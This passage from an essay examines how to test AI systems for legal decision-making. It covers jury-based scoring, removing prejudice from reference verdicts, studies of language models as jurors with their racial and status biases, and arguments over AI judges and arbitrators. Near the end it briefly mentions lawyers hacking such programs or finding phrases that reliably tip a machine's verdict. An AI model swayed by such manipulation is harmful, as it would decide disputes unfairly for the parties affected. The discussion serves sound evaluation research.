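Either kind of agreement score would push developers towards a machine that never finds for the store, although 30 juries did. A tester who compares the whole distribution of answers, as Patel and colleagues did with their survey, would prefer a machine that matches the juries' split. Models already tend to give more uniform answers than people, so the choice of measure is likely to affect real results.

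Single-verdict scores also distort the effect of the shopper's name. They hide the prejudice if most juries still find for the second shopper and magnify it if most do not. Suppose the foreign name had left 45 juries in 100 finding for the second shopper, instead of 55. The highest-scoring machine would then always find for the first shopper and never for the second, turning a gap of 25 points among the juries into a gap of 100 points in the machine's verdicts.

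Scoring a distribution of verdicts directly takes many mock juries, which are expensive. With ten juries, the measured share reaching a given verdict could easily be 15 percentage points from the true share, and even with 100 it would typically be off by several points.

A cheaper method needs only one verdict per case. The tester asks the machine for the probability that a jury would find negligence and then applies a penalty equal to the squared difference between that probability and the verdict, which counts as 1 for "negligent" and 0 for "not negligent". This is the Brier score, which researchers also use to reward people for accurate forecasts of reoffending. For the grocery case, a machine that gives probability *p* has an average penalty of:

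0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*²

The penalty is 0.30 if the machine says it is certain of negligence, 0.25 if it says 50 per cent, and 0.21, the lowest possible, if it says 70 per cent. The machine therefore does best by reporting the true split, and a tester can check over many cases whether it does so, without assembling 100 juries for one spill. But this tests how well the machine forecasts verdicts. A machine that has to decide the shopper's case must find the store either negligent or not, and if it picked its verdict at random to match the juries' proportions, she could fairly complain that nobody had weighed her claim.

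A machine that matches the distribution of human verdicts can also reproduce human mistakes. Suppose a bottle broke ten seconds before the shopper fell, so the law allows only a verdict for the store, but five mock juries in 100 find for the shopper out of sympathy or confusion. A machine that matched this split would get the law wrong five times in 100, and one that always found for the store would score worse for not matching it. Before choosing a method, the tester has to decide which cases the law leaves open and which have one correct answer, and can't do so from agreement rates.

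A tester also cannot assume that a split in an open case is all reasonable disagreement. In *Juror Judgments about Liability and Damages*, Diamond, Saks and Landsman (1998) showed 1,042 people versions of a videotaped trial about a worker's lung disease, written so that liability would be ambiguous. Before deliberating, 51 per cent of them favoured the worker. Ten background characteristics, including age, race, sex, income and smoking history, together explained only 5.4 per cent of the variation in their verdicts. One question about whether plaintiffs generally receive too much or too little money explained 6.9 per cent. The rest could have come from careful differences of opinion or from noise, such as a lapse of attention during the video. Showing the same people the trial again months later would help tell these apart, since jurors who changed their minds without being able to give a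 reason probably had no firm view of what the company owed the worker. A repeat showing would still not catch every error in the grocery verdicts, because a juror who held the second shopper's name against her might do so again.

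## Can a machine keep the community's judgment and drop its prejudices?

Changing only the shopper's name would expose a prejudice that showing jurors the same trial twice would miss, because they would hold it both times. In the invented spill example, she receives 15 fewer findings of negligence in every hundred after the change. A researcher who knows the size of that effect might be able to subtract it from the juries' verdicts and use the adjusted verdicts as reference answers.

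Both supporters and critics of the jury test have reason to want a machine that keeps jurors' judgment and drops their prejudices. The most defensible form of the test takes its answers from impartial jurors, but nobody knows how to find many of them. Critics mainly object to rewarding a machine for copying prejudice, and many would presumably accept jurors' views on hourly inspections without their views on foreigners. But somebody first has to decide which parts of a verdict are judgment and which are prejudice.

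### Deciding what counts as prejudice

American law offers some guidance on the influences that people most often suspect.

| Influence on jurors | How the law treats it | What a tester might lose by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| A party's race or ethnicity | Condemns it, and sometimes lets jurors testify about it | Nothing the law values |
| Sympathy for an injured person | Judges usually tell jurors to disregard it | Attention to how badly people get hurt |
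| Distrust of corporations | Judges often tell jurors to treat a company like a person | The view that a large company can afford more care |
| Hindsight | Asks what the defendant should have foreseen, but can do little to stop jurors using hindsight | Nothing obvious |
| Mercy towards a defendant | Does not invite it, but lets the acquittal stand | A check on harsh laws |

Hardly anyone would defend letting race influence verdicts. Hindsight bias is also an error by the law's own standard, because a store is careless only if it should have foreseen the danger. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research on hindsight bias going back to 1975.

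Distrust of corporations is harder to classify because jurors can reach the same verdict for different reasons. One juror may expect more of a supermarket chain than of a family shop because the chain has records of hundreds of falls and can afford more staff. That expectation is arguably part of judging what care was reasonable in the circumstances. Another juror may assume that companies lie. A tester who removes the whole difference between verdicts against chains and family shops removes the reasonable expectation along with the assumption.

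Sympathy and mercy are much the same feeling, but a juror who pities the shopper breaks the judge's instruction, while many people admire a juror who acquits a thief out of pity. One reason for the difference is that mercy protects a person from the state, whereas sympathy for the shopper takes money from somebody else. Testers who find that reason convincing will keep mercy and remove sympathy, and the rest will treat the two alike.

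Statistics can't separate a community's prejudices from its judgment. An analysis of verdicts might show that the name moved the juries by 15 points and the age of the spill by 30, but it wouldn't show whether either influence was a prejudice. The tester could adopt the law's list of prejudices, which at least has public authority, but that list changes over time and people differ over what belongs on it. *Mock Jurors’ Determinations of Guilt in Sexual Offences Involving Male Victims*, a review of experiments, reports that mock jurors were more likely to convict when a male victim was heterosexual than when he was gay. A tester who relied on the law of 1950 would probably not have corrected for that.

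A tester can also keep adding to the list of influences to remove. The participants in Jaeger's experiments gave a lot of weight to common practice and little to cost. A tester who believes in efficient precaution would call that a mistake and could remove it the same way she removed the name. If she removes every influence she disagrees with, the answer key will contain her own view of reasonable care, and the jury test will have become the justice test.

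### Subtracting the name

Suppose the tester decides to remove only the effect of the name. She could do it in four steps:

1. Collect verdicts on many versions of the spill, varying relevant facts such as its age and, independently, the shopper's name.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the share of juries finding negligence from all of these facts, including the name.
3. Decide what to put in place of the real name, which could be one name for every shopper or an average over several.
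4. Use the model's prediction with that substitution as the reference answer for every shopper.

The tester includes the name in the model and neutralizes it later because, if it were left out, the model would attribute its effect to whatever is correlated with it. If most of the foreign-named shoppers in a set of court records had sued the same chain, for example, their losses would lead the model to rate that chain as unusually careful.

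A common model of this kind works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If *p* is the share of juries that find negligence, then:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × (age of spill) + *c* × (foreign name)

The last variable is 1 if the shopper has a foreign name and 0 if she has a familiar one. With the familiar name, 70 juries in 100 find negligence, so the odds are 70 ÷ 30, or 2.33. With the foreign name, 55 in 100 do, so the odds are 55 ÷ 45, or 1.22. The foreign name therefore multiplies the odds by about 0.52, and *c* is the logarithm of that number.

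Under the model's assumption that a foreign name multiplies a shopper's odds of winning by 0.52 for every spill, the tester can correct cases that juries heard under only one name. Suppose a spill had been on the floor for 15 minutes and 55 juries in 100 found for a shopper with a familiar name. The shopper's odds were 55 to 45, or 1.22. Multiplying them by 0.52 gives 0.64, so about 39 juries in 100 would find for a shopper with a foreign name. The table shows the corrected answers, which depend on the name the tester substitutes.

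| Name substituted | 25-minute spill | 15-minute spill |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar for everyone | 70% | 55% |
| Foreign for everyone | 55% | 39% |
| Average, if 80% of customers have familiar names | 67% | 52% |
| Average, counting both names equally | 62.5% | 47% |

Each row removes the prejudice in the sense that it treats the two shoppers alike. For the older spill, the majority verdict is "negligent" in every row. For the 15-minute spill, a machine that followed the majority would make the store pay if the tester had used familiar names or the average for the store's customers. It would clear the store if she had used foreign names or counted both equally.

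The 70 for the familiar name may itself include some favouritism, though people who talk about removing prejudice usually have that figure in mind. The law requires equal treatment without specifying the level. Even jurors who heard no name might imagine a shopper of their own background. To choose a row, the tester needs some idea of how careful the store should have been, which the juries were supposed to tell her.

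### Stand-ins, relevance and other worlds

Deleting the names from the files would be simpler than modelling their effect. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) calls this "fairness through blindness" and points out that other facts, such as a postcode, can stand in for the deleted one. In the spill case, the record might still show that the shopper testified through an interpreter. Watson and colleagues found a similar problem with employment tribunals, where programs that could no longer use the most revealing phrases relied on other signals in the text.

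The tester can't simply delete the interpreter as well. If the store had put out a warning sign in English, the shopper's ability to read it may bear on whether the warning was adequate. If there was no sign, her English has nothing to do with whether the floor was safe. A machine told to ignore interpreters in every case would get the first kind of case wrong. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) raises the general problem that a program can err by ignoring a trait that matters. It proposes calling a prediction unfair when a protected trait, such as ethnicity, affects the prediction more strongly than it affects the thing predicted.

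For the spill, this definition gives opposite results depending on what the machine predicts. If the machine predicts whether the store was careless, the shopper's name has no effect on that, so it should not affect the prediction. If the machine predicts the verdict, the name does lose her 15 points, and a prediction that included the full penalty would count as fair. The definition can't settle whether verdicts are the target or only evidence about it, so the tester has to decide this before using the mathematics.

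The best-known formal account is *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which calls a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different demographic group. The paper applies this definition to predicting success in law school. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that someone must first specify what else would have been different. If the second shopper had been born into a local family, she might have lived in another district and shopped at a store that checks its floors every half-hour. That comparison is useful for studying inequality but wrong for deciding her case, because the court has to judge the store she fell in. The tester should therefore change her name and keep the facts about the floor the same.

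Some prejudices do not depend on any fact that the tester could change. Willmott and Woodhams (2025), in *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?*, showed a video recreation of a real rape case to 156 people in 13 juries. Jurors who believed more strongly in rape myths, such as the idea that genuine victims always report the crime at once, were more likely to vote "not guilty" before deliberating. Every jury saw the same people and the same evidence, so the prejudice lay in how jurors interpreted the evidence. A tester could add jurors' beliefs to the model and predict how people free of the myths would vote. But she would then be choosing jurors by their opinions, which is easy to defend for rape myths and much harder for views about corporations.

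Hindsight is also difficult because every negligence verdict follows an accident. Court records therefore contain no verdicts on stores where nobody fell, and a model cannot learn from them how much the fall influenced the verdicts. To measure that, a researcher would have to run an experiment in which some people judged the inspections before learning about the accident. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* makes a similar comparison with language models, asking them for probabilities before and after they learn an outcome, with and without an instruction to ignore it.

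### Language models as jurors

A language model might already answer as a corrected jury would, which would make the equation unnecessary. Arbel's replications suggest that models have learned a good deal about how people judge carelessness, and developers train them to avoid discrimination. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports further ways to reduce their biases.

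The most direct evidence comes from *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025), which repeated a mock-jury experiment by Bailey Fraser and colleagues, using GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024, as the jurors. Each model read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial, rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and gave a verdict. The transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race and job, the number of accusers and the number of years before the report. Each model judged each version 32 times, for 2,304 verdicts in all.

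The models convicted in 21 per cent of sessions, compared with 49 per cent for Fraser's human jurors, although the models' average rating of guilt was slightly higher (64 against 59). The models apparently required more proof to convict. Their ratings also varied much less. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically fall from the average, was between 22 and 32 points among people, but 12 for GPT-o1, 10 for GPT-4o and 3 for Claude. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* similarly found that models' sentences varied less than those of retired judges.

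Consistency can be a poor sign of good judgment, however. Sun and colleagues' published regressions imply that Claude convicted in only a handful of its 768 sessions. A juror who almost never convicts will treat defendants of every race alike, even without weighing the evidence.

The next table compares the effect of each change on the models' odds of convicting with what Fraser and colleagues found among people.

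| Change in the case | Effect on the models' odds of conviction | Effect on human jurors |
|---|---|---|
| White defendant instead of Black | 1.58 times as high | More convictions |
| Dentist instead of landscaper | 1.25 times as high | No robust effect |
| Five accusers instead of one | 18 times as high | More convictions |
| Report after 5 years instead of 35 | 1.60 times as high | No robust effect |

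If a Black defendant had a 30 per cent chance of conviction, odds 1.58 times as high would give a White defendant a chance of about 40 per cent. People had also been harsher towards the White defendant, so the models may have picked up the pattern from human writing. The dentist's disadvantage and the effect of the delay seem more particular to the models. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* says the models make the same mistakes as humans, but that fits only half of the table. The human comparison group is also narrow, since Fraser's jurors were 752 university students, according to *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?*.

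It is debatable whether the effect of the accusers is a mistake. Five people who independently accuse the same man provide some evidence against him, although Sun and colleagues call the inference a logical fallacy. Courts often restrict evidence of other accusations, partly because jurors may give it too much weight or convict a man for his character instead of for the alleged crime. A tester who removed the effect entirely would go further than logic requires.

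Sun and colleagues also gave the models two transcripts at once that differed in one respect and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. Claude mostly declined to choose. GPT-o1 showed no racial bias in this test and rated the landscaper more likely to be guilty than the dentist, although in separate sessions the models had been harsher on dentists. A developer who checks for prejudice by showing a model both versions at once could therefore miss bias that appears when the model judges defendants one at a time, as happens in court.

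### Companies and victims

A later group of models also treated parties differently according to status. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* gave five models from 2025 an invented employment discrimination case and varied only the employer's prestige. All five awarded the employees more against the prestigious company, from about 1.6 to about three times as much, compared with a human benchmark of three times. Four of the models also raised their opinion of a victim's character by more than people do. An expert witness's university noticeably affects human jurors, but it made little difference to four of the models, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers to that question.

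These figures are rough because each model answered each version only about ten times, and a single model's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The direction of the company effect is more reliable than its size, since it was the same in all five models. It is less clear whether the effect is a prejudice, because a larger award may be needed to deter a richer company.

Patel and colleagues found signs of the opposite attitude to companies in their survey of 26 models and 500 people. The models allowed longer non-compete clauses and lower safety spending than people did, and put the chance that a polluting company would pollute again at 30 per cent, while the median person said 50. A company's lawyer could argue that the models had dropped ordinary people's distrust of corporations, and the opposing lawyer that they had acquired a bias in their favour. The survey can't show who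 is right, because nobody knows the correct figure, and the legal rule that companies should be treated like people doesn't provide one.

The models' lean towards the government is easier to identify as their own. Besides long detention of immigrants, they would accept a 15-minute traffic stop, where the median person said 12 minutes, and a 12-week wait for a criminal trial, where the median person said six. Some of these answers may come from legal texts. The answers do not seem to come from one section of the public, since respondents' age, sex, ethnicity and education made a reliable difference on only three of the 25 questions.

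The models' typical answers were usually close to people's, but the models varied less than people did on most questions. Detention was an exception, where they varied more. When asked what a city should charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park, the models answered exactly $50 at least half the time, while half of the people gave answers $75 or more away from the human median. Where the models vary less, a tester who wants the community's judgment loses the disagreement among its members, which has nothing to do with prejudice.

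The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of some groups than others. On a similarity score where 1 means the same pattern of answers, the models averaged 0.702 with white respondents and 0.686 with non-white ones. The largest gap was for education, with 0.706 for people with a bachelor's degree and 0.687 for people without. These differences are too small to show much about any single question, but they may matter more if a court or company consults the same models thousands of times.

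### Jurors with assigned backgrounds

Researchers can try to restore the missing variety by telling a model which juror to play. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were, from 0 to 10. They then asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 to answer as people with the same demographic profiles. The average error was 2.5 points for GPT-4.1, 2.9 for Gemini and 3.4 for Claude, while people were on average 2.0 points away from their own group's mean. Claude consistently rated the evidence as less incriminating than people did.

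Some of the models made larger errors when they played Black, Hispanic, poorer or less educated jurors. A simulated community would therefore misrepresent some of its members more than others, even if each real juror had been impartial. Harrington and Stillwell reduced the errors by training an open-weight model on their human ratings. This is a promising way to capture jurors' judgment, but the model would also learn their prejudices unless somebody corrected the ratings first.

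Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on JuryBench, a benchmark of 500 invented criminal cases written by GPT-5.4 and checked by a practising lawyer. Each case has two possible defendants with contrasting backgrounds and the same evidence against them. Twenty models each played 12 jurors, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and decided every case with and without a statement from the defendant, making more than 400,000 decisions.

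Wu measured affinity by multiplying two scores, one for the juror's politics and one for whether the defendant's background would appeal more to conservatives or to liberals. Both scores ran from −5 to +5, so the product was positive when the two matched. In most of the models, a better match made the defendant's statement more likely to lead to a less severe verdict, and no model showed a reliable effect in the other direction. Conservative jurors also chose more serious charges than liberal jurors did, as some studies of real jurors have found.

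These results show that models can act out a prejudice, not that they have one. Wu told each simulated juror that "your role background may affect your decision." The human comparison covered 25 cases and 12 people, nearly all of them political moderates, so it could not show whether real jurors respond to affinity as strongly as the simulated ones. A tester who used simulated jurors to represent a community would have to decide how partisan to make them, and the answer key would reflect that decision.

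In JuryBench, many of the defendants' statements expressed remorse or appealed for sympathy, but most decisions stayed the same, and in 15 of the 20 models the average verdict became slightly harsher. The 12 human volunteers also became slightly harsher, often because they took remorse as a sign of guilt. On the 25 cases the volunteers judged, 12 of the 20 models became harsher by more than the volunteers did, and the other eight by less or not at all. Some models may therefore be less merciful than people, but 12 volunteers are too few to show it.

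### Removed, copied or replaced

None of these models behaved like a jury with its prejudices removed. Some influences on human judgment shrank or disappeared. The sympathetic defendant in the war crimes appeal did not sway GPT-4o's decisions, and where an expert witness taught had little effect on four models from 2025. Other influences carried over, including the harsher treatment of White defendants and of prestigious employers. The models also had leanings that were weaker or absent in the people in the same studies, such as the bias against the dentist and the tolerance for long detention. Race still affected verdicts in 2024 models whose developers had worked to prevent bias, so such efforts did not predict the result well.

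Much of this evidence is about models that newer ones have replaced. The mock-jury results date from 2024, the survey of 500 people used models from 2024 and 2025, and the study of victims and prestige used models from 2025. JuryBench tested the most recent models but told them to play partisan jurors, so it does not show how they would decide without an assigned role. In an inexpensive experiment on the spill, a researcher could give a current model the same facts under a few dozen names, several hundred times per name, in separate sessions. A gap as large as 15 points would be obvious.

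If the model found the store negligent equally often under every name, it would have dropped the prejudice, but the researcher would still need human juries to find out whether it had kept the community's judgment. If the model's figure were 62 per cent, she would have to decide whether to compare it with the 70, the 55 or some average before she could say whether it was too high or too low.

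## How the test depends on what the machine is used for

What the model's 62 per cent should be compared with depends on what the model is for. A lawyer who wants to know how the second shopper would do at trial needs to compare it with 55 per cent, the rate at which juries found for her. A judge checking her own rulings needs to know whether the name made any difference. People use legal machines to forecast verdicts, advise the public, check judges and, in a few places, decide cases, and a machine that does one of these jobs well can be unfit for another.

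### Forecasting verdicts

Suppose the store offers the second shopper $28,000 to settle, and a jury would award her $47,200 if it found for her, as Ortega's jury did. With a 55 per cent chance of winning, a trial is worth about $26,000 to her before costs, so she should probably take the offer. If a tool left out the prejudice and gave her a 70 per cent chance, the trial would appear to be worth about $33,000, and she might turn down the better deal.

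A tool for forecasting verdicts should therefore match real juries, including their prejudices. The jury test is right for this job, and a tester can use it without accepting the argument that prejudice is part of the standard. The shopper's lawyer may think juries treat the shopper unjustly, but still needs to know how they treat her.

The system that Lera and colleagues built to forecast American civil cases is a current example. Lawyers were forecasting decisions systematically before that. *Justice Alito* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, describes FantasySCOTUS, a league for predicting US Supreme Court decisions that the post's author launched in 2009. The best players got up to 85 per cent right, and by 2014 he and some colleagues had turned to a machine-learning algorithm for the same task. Juries are probably harder to forecast because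 jurors usually have no public voting record, unlike the nine justices, who have long ones.

The store's insurer could use the same forecast to offer the second shopper a smaller settlement. The tool's score would be the same whoever used it, so a high score doesn't show that insurers should be free to set offers this way. An insurer that did so would extend the jurors' prejudice to people who never go to trial. That is a reason to restrict how insurers use forecasts, but giving the shopper a false forecast would not help her.

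### Advising people without lawyers

Low-income Americans get too little help with 92 per cent of their civil legal problems, according to a figure cited in *From Process to Evidence*, James Bryan Williams's 2026 study of New York's court rules on AI. For many people, a chatbot is the only help available. Williams also reports that, in a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, detection software flagged AI-generated text in about 1 per cent in 2023 and about 18 per cent in 2026. Such software makes mistakes, but they are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

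A machine used as an adviser has to state the law correctly and say how the case might turn out. For the grocery spill, it should tell the shopper that she must show the store had notice of the spill, that a jury could decide either way when the spill had been there for 25 minutes, and roughly how often juries side with people in her position. The appellate test suits the statements of law, and the jury test suits the forecast.

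The shopper with the foreign name needs to know both the law and her odds at trial. If the adviser told her only the law, she would expect too much from a trial, and if she heard only the odds, she might conclude that the law gives her a weaker claim than other people have.

Testers also have to look for what an answer leaves out. Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as a missing authority. A reader can look up an invented case, but the answer contains no sign of a missing one. An adviser could explain notice perfectly and fail to mention that Californians generally have two years to sue over an injury. To catch such omissions, testers need lawyers to list in advance what a competent answer would contain.

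Some of the test questions should also contain mistakes, because people without lawyers make them. A shopper might ask how much the store owes her "since hourly inspections are illegal", and the adviser should correct her before it answers. Williams cites research finding that models tend to accept false premises like this one. He also cites studies in which general-purpose models answered 58 to 82 per cent of case-law questions incorrectly, and commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent. Those studies tested earlier models, so the rates may be lower now.

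Comparing a machine adviser only with a good lawyer would be unfair if its users can't afford one. But bad advice can leave a person worse off than no advice. In New York, anyone who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, with or without a lawyer, and judges can penalize people for citing cases that do not exist. Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI legal writing. A tester could find out by giving volunteers a mixture of sound and faulty advice and recording which they would act on.

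### Checking judges

Judges have begun to consult language models about their own cases. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, describe how Judge Newsom did so in *United States v. Deleon*, a 2024 appeal by a man who had pointed a gun at a cashier. The trial court had lengthened his sentence because it counted this as having "physically restrained" her. Newsom asked three models several times what the phrase ordinarily means and consistently got the answer that it requires tangible force. This matched the dictionaries and his own intuition.

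When a judge uses an AI tool to check her view, its agreement is reassuring only if it could have disagreed. Pruss and Allen expect judges to go "LLM-shopping", rewording a question or switching models until they get the answer they want, much as critics accuse judges of shopping among dictionaries. In a survey that Williams cites, more than 60 per cent of 112 federal judges said they used at least one AI tool. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner predicts that judges will increasingly rely on such tools without always saying so. If a judge doesn't disclose her question, nobody else can tell whether it was neutral.

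Newsom was checking the meaning of a phrase. A more ambitious use would be to check whether a judge relied on legally irrelevant facts, such as a shopper's name. The judge test would be the wrong measure here, since a machine that copied all of a judge's habits would get a perfect score and never flag a problem. The machine would also need to look at more than the judge's opinions. The judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the defendant's personal qualities in their reasons, so a machine that checked only the reasons would have cleared them.

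A tester could build an answer key by inventing several sets of rulings on spills. In some sets, a foreign name would lower the shopper's chances of winning by 15 percentage points, and in the others it would have no effect. She would then count how often the machine found the planted prejudice and how often it reported prejudice that wasn't there. The second count matters too, because judges would soon ignore a machine that reported prejudice in every set.

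A single judge's record is usually too small for even a perfect detector. A researcher needs about 160 comparable cases under each kind of name to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 70 per cent to 55, and few judges decide 320 similar spill cases in a career. The check is more practical for a whole court's decisions, or before a ruling, when a judge could ask a model to decide the case under several names and compare its answers with her own.

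GPT-4o's formalism, which Posner and Saran treated as a weakness in a judge, could be useful in a check on a judge's decisions. When a formalist model rules against a sympathetic party and the judge rules for him, she has a reason to ask whether sympathy influenced her. She may still decide she was right, perhaps because the model gave a weak precedent too much weight. A check only has to prompt the judge to reconsider, so it can be useful even if she often rejects its answer.

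### Machines that decide cases

The clearest current example of a machine taking over part of the decision is in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. It built the system from the reasoning in its past construction awards, and human arbitrators helped refine it. The machine assesses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before it becomes final. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner thinks AI could enter private arbitration before it reaches the courts because it promises faster and much cheaper decisions.

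A tester might use past awards as the reference answers for a system built this way. That would be the judge test with arbitrators in place of judges, and it would reward the machine for repeating any mistakes arbitrators share. These mistakes are hard to correct later, because American courts seldom overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, whereas a court can reverse a trial judge who leaves out the notice requirement. A decision-maker whose decisions get less review should therefore be tested more thoroughly beforehand.

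The human reviewer offers some protection, but how much depends on how often reviewers catch bad drafts. If a reviewer approves 95 drafts in 100 without changes, either the drafts are very good or the reviewer isn't reading them closely. James Bryan Williams makes this point about high acceptance rates in legal work generally. He suggests measuring how often people accept correct output and catch incorrect output. A tester could slip faulty drafts into a reviewer's pile to see how many the reviewer catches.

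Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, cites research in which people deferred to AI systems on morally complex decisions and felt less responsible for the outcome. New York's courts allow judges to delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. In practice, the two are hard to separate if the judge mostly approves what the machine has written.

Several legal scholars argue that a machine that decides cases needs more than good test scores. Avery asks whether a machine's rulings would be law in the full sense even if it copied human legal reasoning perfectly. He calls this the hard problem, and accuracy and bias easy ones, since people can at least imagine how to solve them. Scholars who see a hard problem give different reasons, some of which apply to far more cases than others.

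### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, hold that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgment, a principle they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts somebody today could be a defendant next year, and knowing this should make her take the decision seriously. A machine cannot be put on trial, however accurate it is, so on their account the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

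Their main example is the criminal jury, and the argument is less convincing elsewhere. A juror in the grocery case can imagine slipping on milk, but no juror can be a supermarket chain, and few people think this makes the verdict unfair to the store. Role-reversibility doesn't prevent prejudice either, since everyone on the juries that treated the second shopper more harshly could have slipped on the same floor.

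Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that a system of AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. If the point is to make judges careful, testing, appeals and public scrutiny might do it. This reply works only if role-reversibility has no value in itself, so it will not persuade someone who thinks citizens are entitled to judgment by their equals, however well the AI judges are tested.

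In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes room for mercy, which they think nobody could automate even in principle. A machine could learn to give shorter sentences in the kinds of case where judges do. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could answer that this would only imitate mercy, since mercy involves forgoing a punishment that one could have imposed on a fellow human being. The argument is strongest in sentencing and has little bearing on commercial disputes, such as whether a builder owes a subcontractor for late steel.

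### Being heard, and the duty to decide

A further objection concerns the person who loses. Avery describes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's view that due process is partly a matter of being heard by someone who must answer your arguments in good faith. If a woman went to a small-claims court to contest a fine, a machine could process what she said, apply the rules without error and give her a correct written decision. On Pasquale's view, something would still be missing, because nobody would have listened to her or taken responsibility for the result.

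Avery tested how people respond to AI's role in judging with an invented ruling about the use of a public park. He kept the text the same but varied the description of how it was produced: the court wrote it unaided, used AI for research, or approved a ruling that AI had researched and drafted. He takes the evidence in this area to show that people grant law less authority when machines write it. That attitude could fade as people get used to the machines, as it has with other kinds of automation. If it doesn't, losing parties may be less willing to accept the rulings of a court that adopts a machine, even an accurate one.

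Pruss and Allen base their objection on the judge's job. During a Supreme Court argument, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful way to settle what a statute means might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Pruss and Allen assume for the sake of argument that a language model could predict such a poll accurately, but they still object to a judge letting the model decide. They argue that the American Constitution creates courts in which judges resolve disputes, so a judge who let a poll or a model decide would fail in her duty, just as if she had tossed a coin. They accept that judges will use models as flawed evidence of what a word means, but say a model should never decide whether a pushchair breaks a rule against vehicles in the park.

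Pruss and Allen's argument concerns the interpretation of legal texts, so it needs some adjustment for the grocery spill. The law does let a jury decide whether a store took reasonable care. But jurors, unlike people in a poll, hear the particular case before they decide it, and a model that predicted their verdict would skip the trial. Arbitration differs because the arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement. Two construction companies that choose a machine, understanding what they are agreeing to, give up little that Pruss and Allen defend, but a consumer who accepted arbitration in the small print has a stronger complaint.

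Posner wants a human to decide close calls, which suits cases where the law permits either verdict. Outcome scores can't rank the choices there, so the question is who has the right to choose. According to the University of Chicago Law School's account, he also points out that judges belong to a complex institution, in which they work within a hierarchy and respond to political and social pressure, and that this would be difficult to reproduce in a machine. If the losing side thinks a judge chose badly, it can appeal, criticize her by name and, in many American states, vote against her.

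### Volokh's test of persuasion

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh takes the opposite side. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that people should judge a machine by what it produces, whatever goes on inside it. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker in an American folk story who raced a steam drill:

1. The machine competes with, say, ten average performers of the job.
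2. All of them carry out the same tasks, such as writing opinions in ten cases.
3. A panel of, say, ten experts evaluates the results without knowing which are the machine's.
4. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the average human performer.

Volokh compares the machine with the average judge because courts would be replacing ordinary judges, not ideal ones. When the machine rules on the law or applies it to facts, the experts would judge how persuasive its rulings are. He reasons that if they are persuaded, they have concluded that the result is correct. A program that writes persuasive briefs could draft the best argument for each side and then adopt the more persuasive one. He proposes a separate test for finding facts, such as whether a witness lied.

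The contest is a better test than matching outcomes for a machine that decides cases. Volokh says an AI judge would have to explain its rulings. The contest also needs no answer key, so the tester can include the close cases that the appellate test has to treat as ties.

But persuasion is also least informative in close cases, since a good lawyer can write convincingly for either side. If the experts find both opinions convincing, their choice may depend on small differences in the writing. An opinion that leaves out an awkward fact could also persuade them, unless they have the whole file and both sides' arguments.

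A panel that reads one opinion at a time would miss the prejudice in the grocery case, as the appellate test does. To notice it, the experts would have to see the same case decided under both names.

Volokh expects machines to be given more responsibility gradually, as they perform well. If judges regularly adopt the opinions that an AI staff attorney drafts for them, he thinks it would make sense to let the machine decide cases. As with the arbitrator's reviewer, however, frequent adoption can mean that the drafts are good or that the judges have stopped checking, so the blind contest is better evidence than the adoption rate. Volokh's main practical worry is that people will hack the programs or exploit their glitches. A lawyer might, for example, find a phrase that reliably tips the machine towards her client. A contest of ordinary cases would not reveal that, so the tester would also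 need people who are trying to cheat.

### Reasons and results at the Human Rights Court

If machines that reason well also reached the right results, a tester could measure only whichever was easier. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, looked for this link in recent freedom of expression decisions by the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights. In these cases, the court asks whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law provided for the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

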